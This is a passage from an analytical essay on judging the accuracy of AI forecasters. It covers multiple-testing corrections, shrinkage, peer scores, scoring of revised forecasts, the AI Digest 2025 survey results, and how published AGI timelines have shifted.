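The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 413 forecasters, each one needs a p-value below 0.05/413, or 0.00012, which means a lead of 3.84 standard errors instead of 1.96. Testing every pair requires a lead of about five standard errors. Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation with 80% power takes 31 questions for a single test, about 88 with the correction for 413 tests, and about 136 with the correction for every pair.

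A sign-flip test needs at least 15 questions to produce a p-value below 0.00012. Only ten questions in the AI Digest survey resolved, so no forecaster in it could have got a p-value that low, however good their forecasts.

Bonferroni's correction guards against making even one false claim, which is stricter than many scorers need. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false claims among the forecasters the scorer singles out. The scorer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05k/413, a limit of 0.0012 at the tenth position. The scorer then counts everyone up to position k as different from average.

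Another approach, called shrinkage, estimates each forecaster's skill by pulling the observed average towards the group's:

Estimated skill = m + w(x̄ − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here x̄ is the forecaster's average score over n questions, m is the group's average, σ is the standard deviation of one person's scores across questions, and τ is the standard deviation of true skill across people. Suppose σ is 1 and τ is 0.2. If A beats the group's average by 0.6 over five questions and B beats it by 0.4 over 40, A's lead shrinks to 0.10 and B's to 0.25. B then ranks first because B's lead is based on many more questions.

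Scorers can estimate τ by checking how much more the forecasters' averages vary than luck would explain. If there is no extra variation, τ is set to zero and everyone gets the same estimate. If τ is half the standard error, the leader of 413 people will typically stand about 3.3 standard errors above the mean, and w is 0.2. The leader is then about 93% likely to be better than average, but the expected advantage is only a fifth of the observed one.

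With enough questions, a scorer can choose the best forecasters on one set and test them on another. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus compared the ten best of 96 AI forecasting bots with its ten professionals. The bots had entered a tournament of 348 questions, and the professionals answered 93 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on the other 255, then compared the two teams on the 93. If it had also chosen the bots by their scores on the 93, the team would have included some that were merely lucky on those questions.

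### Luck among professional economists

Economists have tested whole groups of forecasters since the 1980s. Herman Stekler ranked 24 organisations on their US forecasts in each period from 1977 to 1982 and added up the ranks. Roy Batchelor later corrected an error in Stekler's formula and found that the totals were consistent with the organisations having equal ability. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, point out that this method leaves out anyone who missed a period and can give a good total to someone who occasionally makes a very large error.

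They used the errors themselves, from 309 people who took part in the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2009 and made an average of 20 forecasts each. Because some quarters were harder to forecast than others, they divided each squared error by that quarter's average squared error, so a score of 2 means twice the average. To simulate equal skill, they randomly reassigned the actual errors within each quarter among the people who had taken part, keeping each person's dates of joining and leaving the same. They repeated this 1,000 times.

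The person who beat 95% of the others at forecasting current-quarter output scored 0.249. In the simulations, the forecaster at that rank usually scored between 0.156 and 0.326, so the actual score was no better than luck would produce. The worst forecaster scored 21.5, while the worst in a simulation rarely scored above 15.8.

Some of the best scores belonged to people who had made only a few forecasts. When D'Agostino and colleagues kept only people with at least ten forecasts, the best forecasters of current-quarter inflation and year-ahead output did slightly better than luck would explain, but the best at the other two tasks did not. The poor forecasters also made the good ones look better, because the simulations spread their huge errors across all forecasters. After removing the worst fifth, the researchers found little evidence of differences among the rest and concluded that "some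 forecasters really are worse than others".

Removing forecasters for their bad results excludes unlucky ones as well as unskilled ones, which probably makes the remaining forecasters look more alike than they are.

Shuffling errors among forecasters separately for each quarter also breaks any link between a person's errors in successive quarters. Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, tested forecasters from the same survey with a simulation that preserved correlation over time and between people. They found "convincing evidence" that some forecasters are better. Economists therefore disagree about whether the best forecasters in a survey with decades of data are skilled or lucky, and the answer depends on how they simulate luck.

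A forecaster's skill may also depend on conditions. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, found that some participants in the European Central Bank's survey did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones. If the same is true of AI, the best forecaster during a steady trend may not be the best when progress suddenly speeds up.

### When a correct bold forecast is a bad sign

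People often single out a forecaster for one spectacular success. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that such a success can indicate poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so someone who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one, whereas someone who overreacts to every signal predicts them often and is occasionally right.

Suppose 90 careful forecasters make a total of 20 extreme predictions and get 10 right, while 10 careless forecasters make a total of 200 and get 20 right. An extreme prediction from a careful forecaster is five times as likely to be correct as one from a careless forecaster (50% versus 10%), but careless forecasters made two thirds of the correct ones. A journalist who interviews people after their successes will therefore mostly meet careless forecasters.

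Denrell and Fang support the argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of about 50 economists. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) describes the survey data, which ran from July 2002 to July 2005. An outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes had worse overall records, and the analyst who predicted the most extreme outcomes had by far the worst. The analyst's result covers one person over three years, so the pattern across economists is more informative.

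Scoring people only on surprising outcomes can put a deliberately bad forecaster first. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). A "perfect" forecaster knew the average of the distribution behind each outcome and reported it. An "extremist" always reported that average plus 2.5. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35.

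The remedy is to select by forecast instead of by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping predictions of similar size and comparing each group with its average outcome. In the simulation, this would immediately identify the extremist, because the average outcome would be 2.5 below the forecasts in every group.

Eric Schmidt's correct forecast about AI and mathematics is the kind of success that Denrell and Fang warn about. A scorer would need to see his other bold forecasts about AI, including any that failed, to judge whether it reflected skill. The warning may apply less to AI than to inflation, because most forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks for years. Someone who repeatedly expected more than the consensus may have had a better model.

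### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited participants mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter. Epoch AI, which wrote up the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, counts 421 participants, a few more than are ranked on the leaderboard. About 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters thought it had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch describes these views as fairly common among people who work on AI safety, but they are much less common in the large surveys of AI researchers.

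Of the 11 questions, five were about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models, one about revenue and one about public concern. The table shows the seven that asked for a quantity. The figures in brackets are the updated levels after OpenAI announced its o3 model, partway through the survey.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
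|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
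| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast has an MAE of 10.1 points and an RMSE of 12.3. Cybench accounts for two thirds of the squared error. Predicting no change from the updated levels would have given an MAE of about 30 points, so the participants did much better than the simplest rule.

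Epoch read the few dozen explanations participants gave and suggested two reasons for the Cybench miss. Some participants didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a cybersecurity test because the scores would attract scrutiny.

The median revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and the median forecast of public concern was too high by a factor of 3.2. The revenue question gave participants an outdated starting figure because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even if participants had known this and expected revenue to triple, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

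Participants could also give an 80% interval for each quantity, and between 111 and 149 people gave a valid one. Of the 906 intervals, 77.5% contained the outcome. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than 906 independent intervals would provide, because there were only seven outcomes and intervals for the same quantity tended to succeed or fail together. For example, when revenue grew nearly fivefold, 47 of the 111 revenue intervals missed.

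On the questions about OpenAI's risk ratings, the median participant gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, and 65% that it would do the same for model autonomy. The median was 30% for the company raising its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. OpenAI made all three changes. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much. The fourth question, about persuasion, lapsed when OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

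Other questions had less clear resolutions than the table suggests. The organisers first resolved OSWorld at 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The change raised the median forecast's MAE on the four benchmarks from 8.5 points to 10.1. A major update in July had also altered most of OSWorld's tasks. The coverage figure for OSWorld may predate the new resolution, since the appendix to Epoch's account still uses the old score.

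For RE-Bench, participants were asked to predict the best score on the "original 7" tasks, according to the wording that survives in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. The result of 1.13 is the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of those tasks. Epoch thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. For FrontierMath, participants saw a starting score of about 25% from OpenAI's own testing, but the organisers used Epoch's testing for the outcome, and Epoch's highest score for the same model was 18.7%.

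### Who came near the top, and who kept score

Epoch names two well-known participants: Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who came 14th. If the ranking were random, each of the 413 participants would have a 0.7% chance of reaching the top three. That figure would apply to Cotra if someone had singled her out beforehand. If Epoch would have mentioned any of ten equally well-known participants, the chance that at least one of them reached the top three by luck is about 7%.

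The AI Futures Project lists the staff members who agreed to share their names. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. If their places were random and independent, the chance of all three finishing in the top 41 would be about one in 1,000. But colleagues who discuss AI together hold similar views, and the three did especially well on the same two questions, Cybench and public concern. It's safer to treat their success as one good result for a shared view of AI than as three separate ones. The calculation also leaves out any staff who didn't agree to share their names.

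Eli Lifland, another member of the project, chose the scoring method and was in charge of deciding how questions resolved, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard. This prevented him from advertising a good result under rules he had set, but his colleagues were still competing under those rules, and his choice of scoring method could have affected their results. For example, a method that gave large misses more weight would have helped people who were right about Cybench.

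Nothing suggests that Lifland favoured anyone, and the organisers published their reasons for each resolution. A future survey could still avoid the conflict of interest by giving both jobs to someone with no colleagues in the contest. Scores ran from about −6 to 2. The worst score was about three times as far from zero as the best, so the scoring method probably penalises confident mistakes heavily, as the log score does. People who expected HLMI by 2030 had nearly the same average score as people who expected it later.

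### When people answer different questions

In the AI Digest survey, 380 people answered the RE-Bench question, but only 317 answered the one about revenue. Skipping hard questions makes a forecaster's record look better. If A had skipped benchmark 8, A's MAE would have fallen from 8.5 points to 5.4 and A's RMSE from 11.9 to 5.7, and A would have beaten B on both measures. Comparing the two only on shared questions wouldn't fix this, because the comparison would also leave out benchmark 8.

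One solution is to require every forecaster to answer every question. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, required each AI system to forecast all 1,000 questions in a round. They filled in missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast on the due date for questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and with 50% for questions generated from datasets. They concede that the crowd's forecast may be too generous, but any system could have copied it from the sites.

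Open forecasting sites can't require everyone to answer, so Metaculus uses *peer scores*, which compare each person with the others who answered the same question:

Peer score = 100 × [ln(p) − average of ln(p) for the others]

Here p is the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If A gave it 80% and three others gave it 60%, 50% and 40%, A's peer score is 48. The scores on each question add up to zero, so a hard question doesn't lower everyone's record. With only two forecasters, the peer score becomes the head-to-head score that Metaculus used to compare bots with professionals. The bots' average of −20 in the second quarter of 2025 means they typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the professionals gave it.

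Metaculus ranks forecasters by the sum of their peer scores, because someone can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. Two bots finished 22nd and 24th even though their averages would have put them in the top five. In the sum, a skipped question counts as zero, the same as an average performance. This encourages good forecasters to answer more questions, but it still rewards them for skipping questions where they expect to do worse than others.

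A peer score also depends on who the peers are. Metaculus warns that a good score against bots means something different from a good score against its human users. If only experts attempt a difficult question about AI chips, an average expert among them gets about zero on it, but might have scored well against all the site's users.

A statistical model can allow for this by estimating everyone's skill and every question's difficulty together:

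Score = forecaster's skill + question's difficulty + luck

Suppose the typical Brier score is 0.05 on easy questions and 0.25 on hard ones. If A answers only easy questions and scores 0.06, while B answers only hard ones and scores 0.22, A has the better raw score. But compared with the typical score on the questions each answered, B is 0.03 better and A is 0.01 worse. These estimates are reliable only if enough people answer both kinds of question. If one group answers only easy questions and another only hard ones, no calculation can separate weak forecasters from hard questions. The model also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone, which Rich and Tracy's results call into doubt. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench now uses a difficulty-adjusted version of its Brier Index.

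### Todd's comparison and the LEAP panel

LEAP avoids many of these problems. Since June 2025, it has put the same questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. But most of its published forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, so few have resolved. Todd's October 2026 comparison used the panel's forecasts, other surveys and company leaders' public statements to judge who had been most accurate about AI.

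Todd has an interest in the result, because he was a member of the panel and wrote a 2025 article arguing that AGI might come by 2030. He also graded his own forecasts, though to his credit he reports several embarrassing misses. He forecast that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the same date, but the best score had reached 53% a year earlier.

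By his count, three of his five panel forecasts were within his intervals and two were much too slow. If these are 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do at least this badly about a quarter of the time.

Todd's conclusion that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress is also partly due to scoring the forecasts early. As with A and B's ten milestones, early scoring favours whoever expected fast progress. A benchmark forecast for December that is too low may be proved wrong by July, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. Todd admits that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but it couldn't yet count as a miss.

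The panel's own reports support some of Todd's figures and cast doubt on others. He says most people expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, which is about right for both LEAP's experts and the public. He also says AI had already reached three hours in April. However, METR added the Mythos result only on May 8, while the panel's survey was still open, so many of the forecasters he calls too slow may have answered before then. If so, they failed to anticipate a measurement that was about to appear, which is a smaller mistake than misjudging eight months of progress. Todd's own forecast of six hours would be less impressive if he made it after May 8.

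A second figure looks more doubtful. Todd says most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP's first summary gives about 4.1% as the share of US work hours in November 2024, before the panel existed, and 18% as the median expert's forecast for 2030. Growth at a steady rate between those two figures would give about 5.3% at the end of 2025, close to the actual 5.7%. The panel may have expected no growth for a year, but the 4% could also be a starting value rather than a forecast.

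Todd's section on mathematics relies on the AI Impacts survey, whose median date for AI solving a famous unsolved problem was about 2054. LEAP's median expert was much less sceptical and gave a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is an easier condition, and the September 2026 solution Todd cites would meet it if mathematicians validate the result. Both groups look too slow, but citing only the AI Impacts survey makes experts seem further off than they were.

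The AI Digest survey fits his headline even less well. Its median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, and its forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Todd, forecasting months later, expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The survey's participants were newsletter readers who expect HLMI soon, so they aren't typical forecasters, but neither are superforecasters or company leaders.

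Todd's verdict on company leaders is the hardest to check. He says that if they promised something in six months, it usually took six to 18, so the actual wait was usually at most three times the predicted one. His own forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 looks likely to be wrong by a factor of about five in the other direction, so the leaders may well have done better than he did. But they didn't answer a fixed list of questions, and their best-known statements are the ones journalists and critics chose to repeat, often because they were bold or because events had just confirmed or refuted them. To rank company leaders alongside LEAP's experts, a scorer would have to collect every dated claim each leader made in a given period before checking which ones came true.

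## Forecasts that are revised before the outcome is known

So far, A and B have each made one forecast per question. Many AI forecasters revise their forecasts several times before the outcome is known, so a scorer has to decide which version to count. Like the choice between MAE and RMSE, this decision can reverse a ranking.

### Which version to score

Suppose a yes-or-no question stays open for a year and the event happens on the last day. Forecaster A gives the event a 20% probability for the first 300 days and 90% for the last 65. Forecaster B gives it 50% all year.

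| Forecast that counts | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| The one standing on 1 July | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| The one standing on 1 December | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Last | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Average over the year | 0.53 | 0.25 |

A's average squared error is (300 × 0.64 + 65 × 0.01)/365, or about 0.53. The 65 days at 90% were too few to offset the 300 days at 20%. For a lower average than B's, A would have had to switch to 90% by mid-May.

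Scoring the first forecast rewards people who judged well before the news came in, which matters to a government that has to act early. But if people can start on different days, it also rewards waiting. Scoring the last forecast mostly rewards following the news, and someone who knew little about AI could do well by reading the headlines shortly before the outcome is known. Scoring everyone's forecast as of a common date gives them all access to the same news, but the winner may depend on the date, so the scorer should fix it in advance. Averaging each person's score over time rewards being right early and reacting quickly. It also favors people with more free time, since someone who checks a question every day will usually beat an equally good forecaster who checks it once a month.

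Good Judgment's public forecasting site, GJ Open, averages a forecaster's daily Brier scores. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that a forecast carries forward each day until the forecaster replaces it. Days before someone's first forecast don't count, so a latecomer can have an excellent average. For its rankings, the site therefore compares each person's score with the crowd's median score on the same days and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which that person had a forecast. Someone who joined for the last 65 days of a year-long question would keep 18% of their lead over the median.

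Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a similar average, except that the time before a first forecast scores zero, the same as a chance-level guess. Metaculus prefers averages because they encourage people to update, but acknowledges that scoring one-off forecasts works well when everyone answers at the same time. It also has a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one moment, normally when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. The site often hides the crowd's forecast at first so that people can't copy it. The spot score seems better than the average for judging someone's own insight.

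Averaging scores over time can also reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs when a question can close early. Suppose a question runs for two months, and the event has a 30% chance of happening at the end of the first month and no chance after that. If the event happens, the question closes and only the first month counts. If it doesn't, everyone forecasts 0% for the second month, which halves the average penalty for their first-month forecasts. A forecaster who believes 30% then gets the best expected Brier score by saying 46%. Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the full scheduled period and counting the time after an early resolution as zero, so 30% is again the best forecast. The correction matters for AI timelines because many of the questions can resolve early only as yes.

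Metaculus suggests thinking of each day of a question as a separate question. This is a good way to understand the incentives, but the days are not separate evidence about skill because they all depend on one outcome. In the example, a t-test that treated the 365 daily loss differences between A and B as independent would give a t of about 22 in B's favour. If the event hadn't happened, A would have had the better average, 0.18 against 0.25. A scorer should therefore average each forecaster's scores within a question and count the question once. More revisions only give a fuller picture of how a forecaster handled that question.

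### The AI Digest survey before and after o3

The AI Digest survey for 2025 shows how much a few weeks can matter to a forecast. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored much higher than earlier models on some of the survey's benchmarks.

Daniel Kokotajlo ranked 41st of the 413 participants. According to the AI Futures Project, he ranked 8th of the 138 who forecast before o3 was announced. Only seven of the 40 people ahead of him had therefore forecast before the announcement, whereas about 13 would be expected if timing made no difference to rank. His colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen, who ranked 10th and 16th overall, were 8th and 14th of the 275 who forecast after the announcement.

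Kokotajlo's rank improves only modestly, from the top 10% of all forecasters to the top 6% of the early ones. The early and late groups may also have differed in other ways, since forecasters weren't assigned to them at random. Still, his rank among the early forecasters is the better measure of his skill, because the overall ranking compares him with people who knew something he couldn't have known.

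The announcement had its largest visible effect on forecasts for FrontierMath, the test of hard mathematics. The best score had been 2%, and afterwards the organisers gave participants a best guess of 24% for o3. Binksmith and colleagues note that o3 had already exceeded the early group's median forecast for the end of 2025, a year early. The final result was 40.7%, which Epoch AI puts about 30 points above the early median and about 10 points below the later one.

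The median of all the forecasts was 40%, very close to the actual result, but part of that accuracy was luck. The median combined one group that had expected roughly 10% with another that had expected roughly 50%, and a different mix of early and late answers would have changed it.

Epoch AI attributes the later group's error to slight "overupdating", meaning people reacted too strongly to o3. Some of the error may instead come from a change in measurement. The organisers' 24% relied on OpenAI's testing, while the outcome came from Epoch's tests, on which o3 never scored above 18.7%. The group's median implied a rise of about 26 points from the figure they saw. The best score on Epoch's tests rose by 22 points, so the group overestimated the gain by only about four.

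On SWE-bench Verified, some survey participants started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3. Binksmith and colleagues say they didn't count that score because the model had been allowed five attempts at each problem, while the survey's rules allowed one. On Cybench, participants saw a best score of 35%, though the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for an earlier OpenAI model, o1. The organisers didn't know about this result at the time. The date of a forecast therefore shows which results were available, but the forecaster may not have been told about all of them.

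A scorer can reduce these problems by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same day. If A says 30% when the crowd says 10%, and both later say 50%, any lead A has over the crowd comes from the first forecast, because a forecaster gains no advantage by copying the crowd after the news.

### What revisions show before the outcome

Revisions can provide some evidence about a forecaster while a question is still open. A forecaster who knows today that next month's forecast will be 60% should say 60% now. A good forecaster's revisions should therefore not be predictable from earlier ones.

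Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether successive revisions to forecasts of the same event tended to go in the same direction. Across forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, he found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests. The forecasters seem to have responded to news too slowly, making part of the needed revision at first and the rest later.

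The test is easy to misapply to AI dates, because a sensible forecaster may expect most revisions to go in the same direction. Take again A's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI within five years, with the same chance each year. There is an 87% probability that the first year passes without AGI, in which case A's probability for the original deadline falls to 43%, and a 13% probability that AGI arrives and A's probability rises to 100%. The small, likely fall and the large, unlikely rise cancel out, so the average change is zero. A would probably make a steady series of downward revisions, and they would be rational.

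A forecaster's revised median date can differ, on average, from the current median. If a year passes without AGI, A's median moves from five years after the first forecast to six. Allowing for the chance that AGI arrives during that year, A should expect the median to move about 0.3 years later. The mean date has no such expected drift, so Nordhaus's test suits mean dates better than the medians that AI forecasters usually publish.

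Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, ask how much a forecaster should move in total. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, including the final change to 0 or 1. For a rational forecaster who starts at p, it should on average be

Expected movement = p(1 − p)

If a rational forecaster starts at probability p, the squared changes in the forecast have an expected total of p(1 − p) by the time the outcome is known. The next probability should on average equal the current one, so the expected squared change at each step is the expected square of the next probability minus the square of the current one. Adding up the steps cancels everything except the expected square of the final probability minus p². The final probability is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its average is p. The expected total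 is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p).

A forecaster who starts at 20% should therefore move 0.16 on average. Suppose A's forecasts go from 20% to 50%, 30%, 60% and finally 100%, when the event happens. The movement is

0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.38

This is more than twice the expected amount, but it is weak evidence about A because the formula gives an average over all possible outcomes, and here an event with a 20% chance happened. A forecaster who stayed at 20% until the event would have moved 0.8² = 0.64. If the event hadn't happened, the same forecaster would have moved only 0.2² = 0.04. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, as the formula requires.

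Since movement can't be negative and must average 0.16, a rational forecaster could show movement of 0.38 or more up to 0.16/0.38 = 42% of the time. A tighter bound in Augenblick and Rabin implies that a single path starting at 20% would need movement of about 2.2 to be suspicious at the 5% level. They also show that a single path can't be suspicious for moving too little, because news may arrive in many tiny steps.

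The test becomes useful with more questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main version only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 19 questions if each forecast started at 20%. They applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters in a tournament on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question also tended to show this on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal habit. Random errors in reporting probabilities also add movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the full 20%.

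Nordhaus found that forecasters reacted too slowly, while Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasters moved too much. The results are compatible because they come from different people, and professional economists may be more reluctant to change a published number than volunteers in a tournament. Neither test measures accuracy. A forecaster who misses important news can still pass Augenblick and Rabin's test, because their revisions look like those of a rational person who never received it.

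### How published AGI dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has published several versions of its dates. Eli Lifland says on AXRP that when the project's staff began writing *AI 2027*, the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median at the time. Sarma and colleagues then record a move to about 2030 in late 2025. In 2026 the project published medians for the full automation of coding, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update describes Lifland's revision only as similar in size to Kokotajlo's. The dates in the table come from a news report, AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

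| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | About 2027 → about 2030 |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full coding automation | 2029 |
| February 2026 | Lifland | Full coding automation | Early 2030s |
| First-quarter update, 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 → mid-2028 |
| First-quarter update, 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 → mid-2030 |
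| Next update, 2026 | Project's timelines | Automated Coder | Slightly earlier |

The third column shows that Kokotajlo's 2027 and 2030 dates are for AGI, while his 2028 date is for AI that replaces programmers, which he expects sooner. The three dates therefore can't be read as one forecast that moved later and then earlier. Only the move from late 2029 to mid-2028 compares the same milestone. That is still a big change, because it cut the expected wait from nearly four years to a little over two in about three months.

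New evidence explains only part of the AI Futures Project's revision to its timelines. The project also cites its switch to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, the measurements its model relies on. A new version of a measurement can change the estimated trend even if AI progress hasn't changed. The project changed its model again in the next update, and says its timelines got only slightly shorter while its "modeling and evidence base have noticeably improved".

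A forecaster who changes the data and the model together can separate their effects by running the old model on the new data. Suppose the forecast moves from 2033 to 2030. If the old model gives 2032 with the new data, the data account for one year of the change and the new model for two. Running the new model on the old data gives another estimate of the split, which may differ. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it graded *AI 2027*. Progress on time horizons was 0.66 times the pace predicted by one older version of its model and 1.04 times the pace predicted by another. The project said that its newer model, if used in April 2025, would have given a figure between those two.

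Forecasters can also revise their estimates of the past. The project found that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the scenario's start. A scorer therefore shouldn't attribute all of the shortfall against the scenario to slow progress during 2025.

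Forecasters sometimes revise a forecast just because they have thought about it more. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster placed his own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at his numbers again and said he was much closer to Lifland. He added, "My views aren't that stable on reflection". A scorer who recorded his first comment would therefore grade a different forecast from one who recorded his revision.

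The tests of revisions are of little use for this history. Lifland and Kokotajlo work with the same model and evidence, so their moves in early 2026 are closer to one revision than two. Kokotajlo's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, so they didn't drift steadily in one direction, but a handful of revisions is too few to establish a correlation.

Augenblick and Rabin's formula doesn't apply directly to dates either, because dates have no fixed scale like the 0 to 1 of a probability. They prove that any series of revised averages could come from a rational forecaster if the forecaster's initial uncertainty is unknown. For a mean date, the expected total of the squared changes equals the initial variance. If A's AGI date has a standard deviation of five years, the squared changes should add up to 25 on average by the time AGI arrives, and a revision of 1.5 years contributes only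 2.25. If A had claimed a standard deviation of one year, the square of that revision would already be more than double the expected total. Forecasters who want others to judge their revisions should therefore publish a range with each date.

Uncertainty should shrink on average as evidence comes in, but a given update can increase it. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its range of dates for the Automated Coder. The project expected it to, but said the range could widen if progress looked slower, because the remaining probability would then be spread over more distant years.

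Metaculus medians are useful for tracking revisions because a question's wording and resolution rules stay the same while the forecasts change. But the site has separate questions for weaker and stricter definitions of general AI, and a chart that switched between them would show a jump even if no forecaster had revised a date. A median can also move because different people are answering. If five users forecast 2028, 2030, 2034, 2040 and 2050, the median is 2034. If two more users then forecast 2027 and 2029, the median becomes 2030, although nobody has revised a forecast. The Community Prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, so it can also shift when some users update and others stop visiting. A scorer would have to follow the same users over time to find out whether they had changed their minds.

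### Responsiveness and escape

There is good evidence from geopolitics for frequent revision. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied a four-year tournament with over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the less skilled tended to make rare, large ones or repeat their first answer. Researchers on the project add in Scientific American that about half the participants were randomly chosen for an hour of training, after which they updated in smaller, more frequent steps and were more accurate than the others. The random choice makes it likely that the training improved accuracy, though it might have done so in some way other than by changing how participants updated.

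The scoring method may also explain part of the link between updating and accuracy. If scores are averaged over time, a forecaster who checks the news often will do better than one with equal judgement who doesn't. Comparing questions instead of people can hide the benefit of updating. Readers discussing *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* noted that people revise most on questions where surprising things happen, and that those questions are harder anyway.

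But revision can also let a forecaster avoid ever being wrong. Someone who says in 2020 that AGI is five years away can say the same in 2025 and again in 2030. This can be a coherent belief, as the example of a constant yearly chance showed, but the latest date never arrives. A forecaster who has published several dates can also point later to whichever was closest. If A said 2027 from 2023 to 2026 and then 2031 until AGI arrived at the start of 2030, A could claim to have been one year off, but averaging the error over the time each date stood gives (3 × 3 + 4 × 1)/7, or about 1.9 years.

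The solution is to let forecasters revise their forecasts but not withdraw them. GJ Open doesn't let anyone delete a forecast, so that they can't remove one that is about to score badly. Scorers can apply the same rule to public AI forecasts by keeping every version with its date. Kokotajlo's earlier median of about 2027 would stay on his record alongside the later ones. A median is a 50% forecast, which gets the same Brier score whatever happens, so it would help to keep the probabilities he gave for other years too.

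A group that publishes regular updates, explains its changes and grades its old predictions is much easier to hold to account than a pundit who quietly stops mentioning a predicted date. It would be perverse to penalize the group for inconsistency but not the pundit.

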